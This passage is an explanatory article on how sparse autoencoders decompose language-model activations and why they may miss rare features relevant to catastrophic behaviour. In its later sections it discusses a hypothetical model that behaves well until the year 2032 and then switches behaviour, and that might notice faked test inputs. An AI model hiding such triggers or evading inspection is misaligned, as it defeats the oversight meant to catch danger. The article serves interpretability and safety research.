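# How sparse autoencoders find features in neural networks, and why they may miss rare ones

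## Features in activations and how a sparse autoencoder learns them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts that people can understand. It takes a vector that the language model computes partway through processing an input and approximately rebuilds it by adding up a few directions from a long learned list. Many of these directions match something recognisable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, another for neuroscience, and some that respond to security holes in code or to deception.

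Sparse autoencoders are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs instead of only observing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people design how a network learns but do not specify what it learns. Sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023, when researchers used them on very small language models. Within a year Anthropic and OpenAI had trained them on their own commercial models, and researchers have since published ready-made ones for several families of open models.

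Sparse autoencoders are of interest partly for safety. If a network represents something dangerous internally, a list of the directions in its activations might reveal it before it shows in the network's behaviour. But training lowers the autoencoder's average error over a sample of text, so a direction that matters on one input in a billion hardly affects the result. The directions behind a catastrophic input (one on which the network does something that must never happen) may be this rare.

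### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many experiments still use, each activation has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. An activation depends on the earlier tokens as well as the current one, so the same word can produce different activations in different sentences.

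In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activation after layer $\ell$, and a rescaling step is left aside, the rule is

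$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the activation at layer $\ell$ equals the token's original vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to look for what the network has computed. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because its vectors have fewer dimensions than those inside the MLP and take less compute to process, and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough for many features to be present but before the network specialises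 in predicting the next token.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a passage is in French or that it mentions a bridge. This definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three more precise ones. Defining a feature as any function of the input would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the word to properties that people understand seemed too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no one has yet described. The paper settles for a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but advises against committing to any definition too early.

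Most research adds the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation $x$ is then roughly a weighted sum,

$$x \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + \dots,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th feature and $a_i$ is how strongly it is present. For any one token nearly all the weights are zero, since a sentence about bridges is not also about Korean grammar, protein folding and tax law.

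A sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions in activation space, and there are reasons to expect this. Most of the computation in a network consists of linear functions, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, which it could not do with a more tangled encoding. In a well-known early finding about word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a result close to "queen". Researchers can also change what a model writes by adding a direction to its activations. But Barez and colleagues list a good number of counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting dimensions, and treat the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings.

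### Superposition

It would be simplest if every feature had a neuron to itself, so that one could read the features off the individual numbers. Often this fails. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, recall a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the residual stream there is even less reason to look at single numbers, because nothing in the architecture distinguishes its axes from any other set of directions. (How far neurons elsewhere in the network can be read directly is still in dispute.)

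The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so some must overlap once the features outnumber the dimensions, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. But the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with $d$.

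*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colour, where three colours have to share two dimensions. Suppose that red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart in a plane:

$$f_{\text{red}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_{\text{green}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_{\text{blue}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

We read a colour back by multiplying the activation by that colour's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The table gives the results.

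| Colours present | Activation | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only red is present, the readings for the other two colours are false, but they are negative, so a rule that sets negative numbers to zero removes them. When red and green are both present, their readings are half their true values. With all three colours present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features if those features seldom occur together.

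Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions, and varied how often each feature was present. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In the pentagon, a feature that is present also produces positive readings for some absent features, so setting negative readings to zero no longer removes every false reading. The experiment also shows that a network may not store a feature at all, in which case no method can find it in the activations.

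Recovering features from activations is harder for a purely linear method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2026 result that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. Nonlinear methods, including sparse autoencoders, can instead suppress small, infrequent interference, but they understate the values of the active features as a result.

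Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each thing to have its own, and that methods like the one described next can find interpretable directions even without superposition. The success of these methods is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

### From sparse coding to the training procedure

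Sparse autoencoders grew out of sparse coding, which looks for a dictionary of basic patterns such that each signal in a collection is a sum of only a few of them. Signal-processing researchers had already studied this problem with fixed dictionaries when Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 to learn the dictionary from unlabeled data. They applied the idea to photographs of natural scenes and obtained patterns similar to those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Sparse autoencoders apply the same approach to a network's activations instead of photographs.

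Classical sparse coding runs a search on each new signal to find the best combination, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a learned function that computes the combination in one step.

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run the language model over a large corpus and record the activation at the chosen layer for each token. The language model itself stays unchanged. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on educational web pages and processed the activations in batches of 20,480 tokens. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest run on GPT-4, in passages of only 64 tokens each.

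The encoder then turns each activation $x$, with $d$ entries, into a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one hidden unit, or latent, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero. The number of latents, $m$, is called the width. It is usually much larger than $d$, which makes the dictionary overcomplete. The three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet ranged from about 1 million to about 34 million latents.

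The decoder adds up the dictionary directions in the proportions that $z$ gives:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. Templeton and colleagues call latents "features", as do many papers, but it helps to distinguish the two terms because a feature belongs to the language model, and a latent may or may not match one.

What remains is to measure how good the result is and to improve it. In the original version the quantity to minimise is

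$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1\ \Big].$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes activity. It multiplies the L1 norm $\|z\|_1$, which is the sum of the entries of $z$, by a number $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct activations well from many small contributions with no clear meaning. If $\lambda$ is very high, almost every latent becomes inactive and the autoencoder loses information.

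The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the expectation, the average over all the activations that the language model would produce on some ideal distribution of text. Nobody can compute this. What the computer minimises is an average over the $N$ tokens that happen to be in the sample:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z_n\|_1\Big).$$

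The difference hardly matters for common features, because a large sample contains them in about the right proportion. But a feature that never appears in the sample adds nothing to the sum, so changing the weights to capture it cannot lower the loss. A feature that appears once affects only one of the $N$ terms.

Training updates the weights in the standard way. For each batch, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

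Researchers want to keep the number of active latents, $\|z\|_0$, small. Its average over inputs is called L0. This count does not respond to small changes in the weights, so training cannot use it to determine which way to adjust them. The loss therefore penalizes the sum of the entries of $z$, which does respond. But the sum can shrink without any fewer latents being active, because halving all of $z$ and doubling the length of the dictionary directions gives the same $\hat{x}$ at half the penalty. Researchers prevent this by fixing every direction at length one or, as Templeton and colleagues did, by multiplying each entry in the penalty by the length of its direction.

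The loss measures only how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs an activation and how few parts it uses, so we have to infer that those parts are the language model's own features. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse coding theory supports this inference when the true feature directions are nearly at right angles to one another. In large language models they probably aren't, in which case several different decompositions can fit the same activation.

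### An example with numbers

The three colours can serve as a dictionary. In this example, the activation is $x = (0.9,\ 0.1)$, the encoder uses the dictionary directions as its weights, both offsets are zero and $\lambda = 0.2$.

The encoder's readings before ReLU are 0.9 for red, −0.36 for green and −0.54 for blue. ReLU removes the negative ones, which leaves the code

$$z = (0.9,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad \hat{x} = 0.9 \times (1,\ 0) = (0.9,\ 0).$$

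The rebuilt vector misses the activation by $(0,\ 0.1)$, so the squared error is 0.01. The penalty is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, so the loss is $0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19$.

With 0.96 of red and 0.12 of green, the decoder returns $(0.9,\ 0.1)$, apart from rounding, so the reconstruction error is zero. But the penalty is then about 0.215, which makes the total loss higher than without green. Training would therefore favour leaving green out even if the language model really had stored a faint trace of it in this activation.

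The penalty also distorts the feature that the code does include. Lowering the red entry from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the squared error to 0.02 but reduces the penalty to 0.16, so the loss falls from 0.19 to 0.18. The best single-latent code therefore understates red by 0.1, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

With the code held at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the error $(0,\ 0.1)$ moves the red direction from $(1,\ 0)$ to about $(1,\ 0.018)$ in one step. This turns the direction one degree towards the activation and reduces the squared error on this token from 0.010 to 0.007. Every token on which a latent is active updates its direction in the same way. The direction settles where these updates balance, and features that appear often contribute more of them.

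### Versions of the method

Most later versions change how the autoencoder determines which latents are active, at first to address shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using a latent whose reading is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes still above zero, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets these small false readings through. Lowering the offset until they fall below zero removes them, but it also lowers every true reading by the same amount. The autoencoder has to determine both whether a feature is present and how strong it is, and with ReLU, changing the offset affects both.

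The encoder in a Gated sparse autoencoder uses one set of weights to detect whether a feature is present and another to estimate how strong it is. The sparsity penalty applies only to detection.

TopK removes the penalty, so the loss is just the squared error. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero, which lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly. In the example with colours, $k = 1$ gives the code $(0.9,\ 0,\ 0)$, and lowering the 0.9 to 0.8 would no longer reduce the loss. Gao and colleagues checked for this shrinkage in autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small. They fixed which latents were active on each token, then searched for the values that best reconstructed the activation. For the ReLU autoencoder, these values tended to be higher than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage. They found no such tendency for TopK.

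The weakness of TopK is that it gives every token exactly $k$ latents, however much information the token carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) therefore applied the limit to a whole batch in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. With $n$ tokens in the batch, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries, wherever they fall. Some tokens then used more than 80 latents, while the marker that opens each text, which carries no information about what follows, used only one. After training, the method switches to a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest entries it kept, so that a token's code does not depend on which other tokens share its batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this combination.

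JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold of its own. A reading above the threshold passes unchanged and a reading below it becomes zero. The penalty is $\lambda\|z\|_0$, the count of active latents, so it no longer matters how large the entries are. This brings back the problem that a count does not respond to small changes: moving the threshold a little usually changes nothing for any particular token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that the expected loss does change smoothly. If $\theta_i$ is the threshold of latent $i$, the slope of the expected loss is

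$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid \text{reading} = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

The term $I_i$ is the increase in reconstruction error when the latent drops out at the threshold, $\lambda$ is the reduction in the sparsity penalty from having one fewer active latent, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of readings at the threshold. If $I_i$ exceeds $\lambda$, the threshold should come down. In practice, training estimates the slope from the tokens in the batch whose readings fall in a narrow window around the threshold. This sample is small for a latent whose readings are seldom near its threshold. He et al. chose JumpReLU for Qwen3, as Google did for Gemma Scope, its public collection of autoencoders.

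Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, address a different fault. In a wide dictionary a general latent may stop responding to cases that a more specific latent covers, which researchers call feature absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones. With widths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$ the loss is

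$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \|x - \hat{x}^{(m_j)}\|^2,$$

plus an auxiliary term. Here $\hat{x}^{(m_j)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ latents alone. The first 2,048 latents of their main model had to do as well as possible without help, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Early latents therefore have to cover what is general, while later ones can specialise. Training took about half as long again. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits the design with strong results, but finds that it does not fully cure the known problems and, in particular, does not guarantee that separate training runs produce the same useful latents.

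No version is best overall. On Google's model Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every setting that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda tried, but it disturbed the language model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting. Every version requires someone to choose a level of sparsity, directly or through $\lambda$, and a wrong choice can distort what the latents learn. The versions change the rule for when a latent is active, the penalty or the number of reconstructions, but they all still minimise an average of squared errors over sampled tokens. For rare features, this shared objective matters more than the differences between versions.

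### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating on any input. A latent that is never active doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the main loss provides no gradient to reactivate it. This can happen because the latent's initial direction points to an empty region of the activation space, because a penalty suppresses the latent before it becomes useful, or because other latents already represent the common patterns and too little remains for it to learn.

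The share of dead latents grows with the width of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their autoencoder with one million latents, 35% in the one with four million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest still had the most live latents, nearly 12 million, compared with 2.7 million in the middle one and about one million in the smallest. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no steps to prevent it.

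One remedy is to restart dead latents from time to time, using examples that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. Gao and colleagues instead began training with the encoder weights parallel to the dictionary directions and added an auxiliary loss. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be what the main reconstruction has missed. The auxiliary loss asks the dead latents to rebuild this remainder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|^2,$$

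where $\hat{e}$ uses only the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them. The full loss is $\mathcal{L} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. This gives the dead latents a signal again at about 10% more computing cost, and in the GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million latents only 7% were dead at the end.

The auxiliary loss helps less with rare features than it appears to. It is another average over sampled tokens, and it draws dead latents towards whatever accounts for most of the remaining error. It can also affect latents that have nothing wrong with them, because a latent counts as dead if it stays silent for ten million tokens. A latent that matches a real feature active on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of staying silent that long, if occurrences are independent. For a feature active on one token in a hundred million, the chance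 is 90%. The auxiliary loss then starts to pull the latent towards representing something else. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off roughly sets a minimum for how often a latent can be active, though the small value of $\alpha$ may let some latents fall below it.

### How researchers measure quality

Almost every paper reports L0, the average number of active latents per token. It was below 300 for all three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, and 80 or 160 in the Qwen3 experiments.

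The share of variance explained measures the reconstruction. It compares the autoencoder's squared error with that of a trivial method that always answers with the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_n \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|x_n - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and the trivial method scores zero. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65%, so their dictionaries failed to reconstruct up to 35% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations.

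The remaining measure is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when researchers replace the activation with $\hat{x}$ and let the later layers run as usual. Squared error doesn't capture this, since a small error in an important direction may harm the predictions more than a large one in a direction that the later layers ignore. In the Qwen3 experiments, allowing more active latents had little effect on the variance explained but generally improved the predictions.

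The score depends heavily on the baseline. Many papers report what share of the language model's performance the reconstruction recovers, compared with deleting the activation altogether. Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on this measure. But deleting the residual stream damages a language model so badly that even a poor substitute scores high. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated how much training compute a language model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, and found that it was only 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

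Like the GPT-4 result, the Matryoshka experiments show that a good average can leave out a lot. With 40 active latents per token, the nested version explained 70% of the variance and an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder explained 72%. But in a test of latents for the first letter of a word, the rate of feature absorption was 0.05 for the nested version and 0.49 for the ordinary one. Two dictionaries with nearly the same average error can therefore differ widely in what their latents mean. Neither the Matryoshka result nor the GPT-4 one directly measures the loss of rare content.

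With rare content the reason is plain arithmetic. Return to the three colours and suppose that blue occurs on one token in 100,000. A dictionary without a blue direction rebuilds ordinary red and green tokens with a squared error of 0.01. On a blue token the red and green readings are both negative, ReLU removes them, and the reconstruction is zero, so the squared error is 1. The autoencoder has lost everything about blue. The average error is

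$$0.99999 \times 0.01 + 0.00001 \times 1 = 0.0100099,$$

where a dictionary that rebuilt blue as well as the other colours would score 0.0100000. The gap is a tenth of one percent, less than researchers would normally notice between two training runs. The language model's loss is no more sensitive. Even if its predictions on blue tokens became worse by 10 units, an enormous amount when typical losses are a few units, the average would rise by 0.0001.

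A larger test set does not help with this. He et al. set aside a tenth of their text for evaluation, about a billion tokens, from the same source as the training data. A set this large gives a very precise average, but a feature that is rare in the training text is equally rare in the test text and has the same tiny weight in the score. To find out whether a dictionary covers blue, one would have to collect blue tokens and score them separately, which requires already knowing that blue exists.

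## Rare features, rare inputs and rare combinations

The blue direction in the last example was rare in that its feature was active on only one token in 100,000. People discussing dangerous behaviour also use "rare" to describe an input unlike those in the training sample, an unusual combination of common features, or an improbable output. These differences matter because a sparse autoencoder can handle one kind of rarity well and fail on another.

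### Four things that can be rare

A rare feature has a low feature frequency $p$, the share of inputs on which it is active. For a language model, an input here means one token together with the text before it. Suppose a model has a direction for Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greek. Few web pages discuss Linear B, so the direction is almost always inactive, even though the pages that activate it are neither dangerous nor odd.

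An input can be unlike the sample and still be common in use. He et al. trained their autoencoders on about nine billion tokens of educational web pages, but the Qwen3 models they studied are chat models, which routinely receive conversations that look little like those pages. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives a more worrying hypothetical case, in which a model checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, behaves well if it isn't, and does something completely different if it is. Before 2032 no genuine input triggers the different behavior, and from then on every input does. The trigger's frequency in a sample collected today therefore can't be used to predict its frequency later.

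A combination can be rare even when each of its parts is common. A large sample of text may contain many sonnets, many Korean texts and many discussions of tax law, but no Korean sonnet about tax law. Hilton describes a model in which three neurons each check a different detail, such as the name of the president, and harm follows only if all three fire together. If each neuron fired on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all three would fire on one input in a million.

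A tail event is an improbable outcome, whatever produces it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random inputs to transformers with one, two and four layers and measured how often a particular token was the top prediction. One type of input began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", followed by random capitals and punctuation. They ran more than four billion inputs of each type and selected tokens that were the top prediction with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited the methods they were testing to 65,536 runs. Random sampling with that many runs would usually miss the chosen token entirely, and a sample without the token gives no way to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

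The inputs in these experiments were ordinary tokens in random order, so an improbable output could come from an unlucky arrangement of common features rather than from a rare feature. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. For example, a system that gives a billion answers a day would produce a one-in-a-billion output about once a day.

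### How often a rare feature appears in the sample

For rare features in the strict sense, simple arithmetic gives the chance that the training sample contains them at all. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used 4 billion tokens for their narrowest autoencoders, 16 billion for their widest and 8 billion for the rest. In a sample of $N$ tokens, a feature of frequency $p$ appears $pN$ times on average. If its appearances are independent, the chance that it never appears is

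$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

The table applies this to 8 billion tokens. The last column gives the number of tokens needed for a 95% chance of at least one appearance, which is about $3/p$.

| Feature frequency | Average appearances in 8 billion tokens | Chance of at least one | Tokens needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | almost 100% | 3 million |
| One in a billion | 8 | 99.97% | 3 billion |
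| One in 10 billion | 0.8 | 55% | 30 billion |
| One in 100 billion | 0.08 | 7.7% | 300 billion |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 0.8% | 3 trillion |

The chance falls from near certainty to under 1% as the frequency drops by a factor of a thousand. Moderately larger samples don't change much for the rarest features in the table. For a one-in-a-trillion feature, the chance is 1.6% with 16 billion tokens and about 4% with the 40 billion that OpenAI's researchers used for GPT-4.

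Assuming independence overstates the chance of seeing a rare feature, because a topic that appears once in a document tends to appear again a few words later. Suppose that a feature has a frequency of one in a billion but is active on 100 tokens of every document that activates it. It still appears eight times on average in 8 billion tokens, but because those appearances come in groups of 100, the sample contains an average of only 0.08 relevant documents. The chance that it contains at least one is 7.7%, compared with 99.97% under independence. If it does contain one, the autoencoder gets 100 examples with the same author, style and subject.

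### The argument about catastrophic inputs

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to dangerous behaviour. The Center, which researches the theory of AI alignment, considers an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. The assistant must never suggest anything like a doomsday device. The Center uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour this serious, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic. The goal is to estimate the probability that the assistant behaves catastrophically, even when nobody can find an input that makes it do so.

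Features could help with such an estimate by showing which internal conditions lead to the behaviour. The post's doubt about ordinary sparse autoencoders takes up only three sentences. Written out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. Researchers fit the dictionary to a finite sample of activations.
2. The sample probably contains no catastrophic inputs.
3. The features that matter on catastrophic inputs are inactive on all other inputs.
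4. A feature that is inactive throughout the sample has no effect on training.

If all four are true, nothing in training would lead to a latent for the features that matter most. The post states only the first two outright, and it concludes cautiously that training might not yield features that help estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

There is evidence that the size of the training sample matters more than the usual scores suggest. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with full versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million tokens and very close to the full version at 25 million. They also paired each latent with its nearest counterpart in the full version. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a close match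 at 5 million tokens and 29% did at 50 million. So a dictionary can nearly reach its final average error while most of its latents still differ from those in the full version.

These figures do not directly measure the loss of rare features. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different latents, so a lack of data explains only part of the mismatch. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries learned from a full sample and from a random part of it converge as the data grow without limit, if there is only one best dictionary and certain other conditions hold. Every feature of fixed frequency eventually appears in unlimited data, but any real sample will lack some features because they are too rare.

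### What the sample contains

According to the table, the sample probably contains no catastrophic inputs if they make up less than about one in 100 billion tokens. Inputs this rare can still be dangerous, because a model may process far more text in use than an autoencoder does in training. If they make up one in a trillion tokens, a sample of 8 billion tokens has a 0.8% chance of including one, but 8 trillion tokens of use have a 99.97% chance. The Center makes a similar point about training the AI system itself, which usually spends more time in use than in training.

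The sample may also come from a different source than the inputs the model receives in use. Lieberum and colleagues studied Gemma 2 but used text from the distribution Gemma 1 was trained on. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, used samples of the company's pretraining data, mostly on models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The team also discarded activations of extreme length to keep the training stable. Most of these came from the first token of a text, so the rule probably removes little of interest, but it would also remove any extreme activation produced by a catastrophic input.

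Researchers can bring the sample closer to actual use. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) took dictionaries learned on pretraining text and trained them further on conversations. The users' messages came from two public collections, and the Gemma models wrote the replies. This helps with inputs that are common in conversation but missing from web pages. It does much less for triggers that nobody has thought of, or that a model responds to only when it takes them to be real. Someone who suspected the 2032 trigger could change the dates on newspaper articles and add them to the sample. But Hilton warns that an intelligent model would probably notice other inconsistencies, in which case the feature would stay inactive on them too.

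A stronger objection to the Center's argument is that an input can be about a catastrophe without causing one. Web text is full of murder stories, pesticide labels and accounts of fraud. A feature that matters on a catastrophic input may be active on all of these, which would give the autoencoder plenty of examples. The latents for deception and security holes found in Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that dictionaries learn dangerous subjects. There is also evidence from He and colleagues, whose dictionaries were trained on educational pages, a poor match for how the model is used. Such pages seldom show an assistant refusing a request, but the dictionaries contained latents that pushed the Qwen3 chat models towards refusal. The researchers found these latents by writing an example of a refusal and recording which latents were active on it.

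How likely a sparse autoencoder is to miss a feature depends on how specific the feature is. The Center mentions a "lethality" feature, which might be informative about catastrophe but almost useless for modelling typical inputs. A general feature for lethal things is probably common enough to appear in any large sample. A narrower one, active only when the action the model is about to suggest would kill people, could be absent from the entire sample. A latent that responds to stories about poisoning may not respond when an assistant recommends a poison, and the only sure way to find out is to test it on an example of such a recommendation.

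### When the danger lies in a combination

The premise that the important features are inactive on ordinary inputs fails altogether in an example from the Center's own post. Suppose that a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 particular directions at once, and that each direction corresponds to a feature active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

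$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

No sample will ever contain this combination by chance. But each feature would be active about 80 million times in 8 billion tokens, which is plenty for training. The dictionary could have a good latent for all 20 features, and an investigator who knew how the detector worked could list them and multiply their frequencies. The argument about missing features therefore doesn't apply here, even though the catastrophic input is rarer than anything in the table.

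The multiplication is where the estimate can go badly wrong. Suppose instead that the features tend to occur together, so that once the first is active, each further one is active half the time given all those before it. The probability is then

$$0.01 \times 0.5^{19} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one input in 50 million, and 8 billion tokens would contain the combination around 150 times. The same 20 latents, each with the same frequency of 1%, are compatible with both answers. To choose between them one has to know how the features depend on one another, and a list of directions with their individual frequencies does not include this.

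Superposition also makes the readings of overlapping features unreliable when they occur in unusual combinations, as in the colour example when all three colours were present. This limits the language model too, since its later layers cannot respond to a combination that has cancelled out. If a combination triggers some behaviour, it must have left a trace that those layers can use. A sparse autoencoder may still misread that trace, because its encoder has only one layer and learned from ordinary combinations.

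Even the 2032 model only partly fits the argument. It works out the year on every input, so features for the current date would always be active and the dictionary would probably contain them. The sample would not contain whatever becomes active only after the date check comes out positive. Hilton hopes that methods that examine a model's internals could find this branch without triggering it, since the check is present in the network even when it comes out negative. An autoencoder trained only on activations makes little use of this, because whatever follows a positive check produces no activations until the trigger arrives.

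### The data behind the network's own features

Another objection is that a language model could hardly have learned a feature too rare to appear in any data. The model has a feature only because some training data led to it, so there must be data on which the feature was active or from which the model generalised to it.

This does limit how rare a learned feature can be, but the limit is lower for the network than for the autoencoder. Recent language models commonly learn from trillions of tokens. A feature that occurs once per trillion tokens appears about eight times in 8 trillion tokens, but has only a 0.8% chance of appearing at all in the autoencoder's 8 billion. Eight examples may be too few for a network to learn the feature, but the network has more to learn from if the feature was common in a later stage of training. For example, tool use and conversations with users can make up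 a large share of the data that turns a base model into an assistant, yet be almost absent from web text. An autoencoder trained on web text then has far fewer examples of these features than the network had.

Networks also respond to inputs that never appeared in their training data, as the hypothetical 2032 model would. That model learned the rule that triggers its behaviour from data containing no input that triggers it. Even an autoencoder trained on every token the network had processed would have no examples of the activations that occur when the behaviour is triggered.

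The remaining premise, that an inactive feature does not affect training, holds because the loss is a sum over the sample. When the feature finally becomes active, the existing latents will reconstruct part of it if its direction lies close to a mixture of familiar ones. A text about Linear B, for example, might activate latents for ancient scripts, Greek and archaeology. The part that the latents cannot reconstruct remains as error, which was a hundred times the usual amount on the blue token in the earlier example. A large error can therefore be a sign that an input contains something new, but it does not show what the missing feature represents, and it appears only after the input has arrived. A weak but important feature could also go unnoticed among the ordinary errors, since the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation unexplained on ordinary text.

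The Center's argument therefore applies best to dangers that depend on a feature that is active only on catastrophic inputs. The post does not measure how many dangerous behaviours are of this kind. When a danger comes from a combination of familiar features, the dictionary may have the necessary latents, and the difficulty is then in how those features combine.

### Four ways to miss a feature

If an investigator searches a dictionary's labels for some danger and finds nothing, they cannot tell from this alone which of four things went wrong, and the four problems need different remedies.

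The sample may never have included the feature. The Center describes this case, and the table gives its probability. A wider dictionary or longer training on the same tokens cannot help. Researchers need more data, data from a different source, or a method that does not rely on sampling, such as the Center's proposal to calculate the loss from a model of the activations.

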